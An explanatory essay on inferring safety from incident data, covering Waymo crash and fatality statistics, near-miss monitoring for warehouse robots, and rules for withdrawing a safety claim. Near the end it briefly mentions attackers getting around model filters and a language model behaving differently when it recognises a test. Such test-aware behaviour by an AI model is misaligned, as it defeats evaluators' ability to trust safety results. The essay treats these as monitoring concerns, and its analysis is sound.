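Empty cars also make Waymo's injury figures look better, since 31 of its 64 crashes involved a car with nobody inside. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that across several companies, someone was injured in 44 per cent of crashes involving occupied driverless cars and 14 per cent of those involving empty ones, compared with 66 per cent of crashes of human-driven cars. Jang attributes about 42 per cent of the apparent gap in severity to empty cars. As a rough correction, Waymo might have had about 22 injury crashes instead of 14 if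 all its cars had been occupied. Its injury rate would still have been about 70 per cent below the human rate.

The crash descriptions come from the companies. Jang used a language model to read them, and its reading matched the data on points of contact in only 7 of the 26 crashes where that data showed the automated car hitting something else. The companies' wording may have influenced human readers in the same way. But when Jang used the contact data instead, automated cars still hit something else only about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind in a fairly serious crash, so the wording is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

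None of this applies to companies that don't publish their mileage, because without it nobody can calculate their crash rates. Jang could still compare the kinds of crashes their cars have.

### Why the record says less about deaths

Human drivers in the IIHS comparison were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, or about one per 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles. It had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 33 per cent chance of the same result. By the rule of three, Waymo's record is consistent with a fatal crash rate up to about 2.7 times the human one. Waymo would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate is no higher than the human one.

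Waymo has since driven twice that distance, and at the same human rate its 271.3 million miles would have included about 6 fatal crashes. Its figures for "serious injury or worse" imply 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. That is convincing evidence of a lower rate in the combined category, but Waymo doesn't show how many of the 3 were fatal. The rule's extension to small counts would put the upper limit for fatal crashes below the human rate only if at most one was.

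Even the favourable result would need caution, because those miles span five cities and several versions of the software. Waymo also leaves a crash out of the category until it can obtain a police report. Percentages can be misleading when crashes are few. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance. A fleet no safer than those drivers would still have about a 15 per cent chance of having no serious crashes over that distance.

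The crash record shows that the cars meet the rule that a new system should be no worse than the old one, at least for injuries on these roads, but this is a narrower finding than that they are safe enough. Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether to release each version, and uses the crash record to check that decision afterwards.

### Near misses and other early signs

A company that waits for injuries learns too slowly whether its robots are safe enough. At the tolerable injury rate, the warehouse's 1,000 robots would injure one person every ten years. Even if they became ten times as dangerous, a year might pass before anyone was hurt.

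*Near misses* provide more information because they are more common. If the camera misses 1 person in 1,000 and the scanner catches nearly all of them, the fleet has about 199 near misses a year, or 4 a week. Suppose the company investigates after any week with 10 or more. If nothing has changed, chance alone will cause an investigation about once every three years. If a new uniform triples the camera's miss rate, there is about a 92 per cent chance that at least one of the next two weeks will have 10 or more near misses. The company can then act before the scanner also misses someone.

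The same approach works for general-purpose models with several safeguards. McDermid and colleagues suggest counting each time a safeguard has to act as an incident, so that a developer can set targets for these incidents while other safeguards still prevent harm. If a second filter starts catching many requests that the first one used to block, the first has probably weakened, or attackers have found a way around it.

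To show how rare failures are, incident counts must be divided by a measure of use, such as miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculated 1.67 incidents per million miles for autonomous vehicles, close to the rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes for human drivers. But the autonomous-vehicle incidents came from several places and included near misses and software anomalies, while the miles came only from California, so the two rates are not really comparable. US regulators also raised the threshold for reporting automated-vehicle crashes in June 2025, so a fall in reports after that date would not show that the cars had become safer.

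Some indicators depend on company practice. In the federal data, Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Operators tow cars that cannot resume driving by themselves, even if the damage is slight. Test drivers' interventions are also a poor measure, because a company can reduce them by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over. Zhao and colleagues consider trends in these interventions useful for planning but not as a basis for safety claims.

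The company also has to record whether each error was a miss or a needless stop. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper shows that logs without this distinction can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. A safe outcome after a robot stops doesn't show that stopping was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct from the earlier images what would have happened if it had kept moving.

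These methods are still too slow for national monitoring. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey warned that current data collection could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues had to read hundreds of descriptions by hand, which they consider unsustainable as fleets grow. They want companies to report mileage and crash details in a form that researchers can use quickly.

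### When to withdraw a judgement of "safe"

A company can limit the harm from a mistaken judgement by expanding in stages. It might start with 10 robots and treat each period without a miss as evidence for deploying slightly more. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier research on *confidence bootstrapping*, a policy of this kind for self-driving cars. Expanding in stages exposes few people while the evidence is weakest, but it offers little protection against a condition that first appears when the fleet is large.

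The company should also decide in advance which observations would make it change its mind. Otherwise a manager with orders to fill can explain away each miss as it happens. For the warehouse, the rules might be:

| Observation | Response |
|---|---|
| 10 or more near misses in a week | Slow the robots and look for a cause |
| One person missed by both camera and scanner | Stop the robots at that site until someone has explained the miss |
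| Four such misses across the fleet in a year | Withdraw the claim that the system meets its target |
| Any cause found to disable both camera and scanner | Withdraw the claim at once, even if nobody was hurt |
| A new uniform, site or version of the detector | Recalculate how much of the old record still counts |

The limit of four comes from the target of 5 misses in a million. At that rate, the fleet should average one miss a year that neither device catches, and four or more would occur by chance in only about 2 per cent of years. The company can find these misses only by checking another record, such as a door sensor's.

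When both devices miss for the same reason, a faster response is needed because the claim of 5 in a million assumed that their misses were independent. If an engineer finds, for example, that dust from one conveyor blinds both devices, the calculation no longer supports the claim, however clean the record is. Uber and Cruise each lost public confidence, and eventually their driverless programmes, after one widely reported crash. Investigating one crash can expose a wrong assumption that went untested over millions of uneventful miles.

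The same reasoning applies to a language model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. A developer who discovers this should withdraw every conclusion that relied on tests the model could have recognised, even if the model passed them all.
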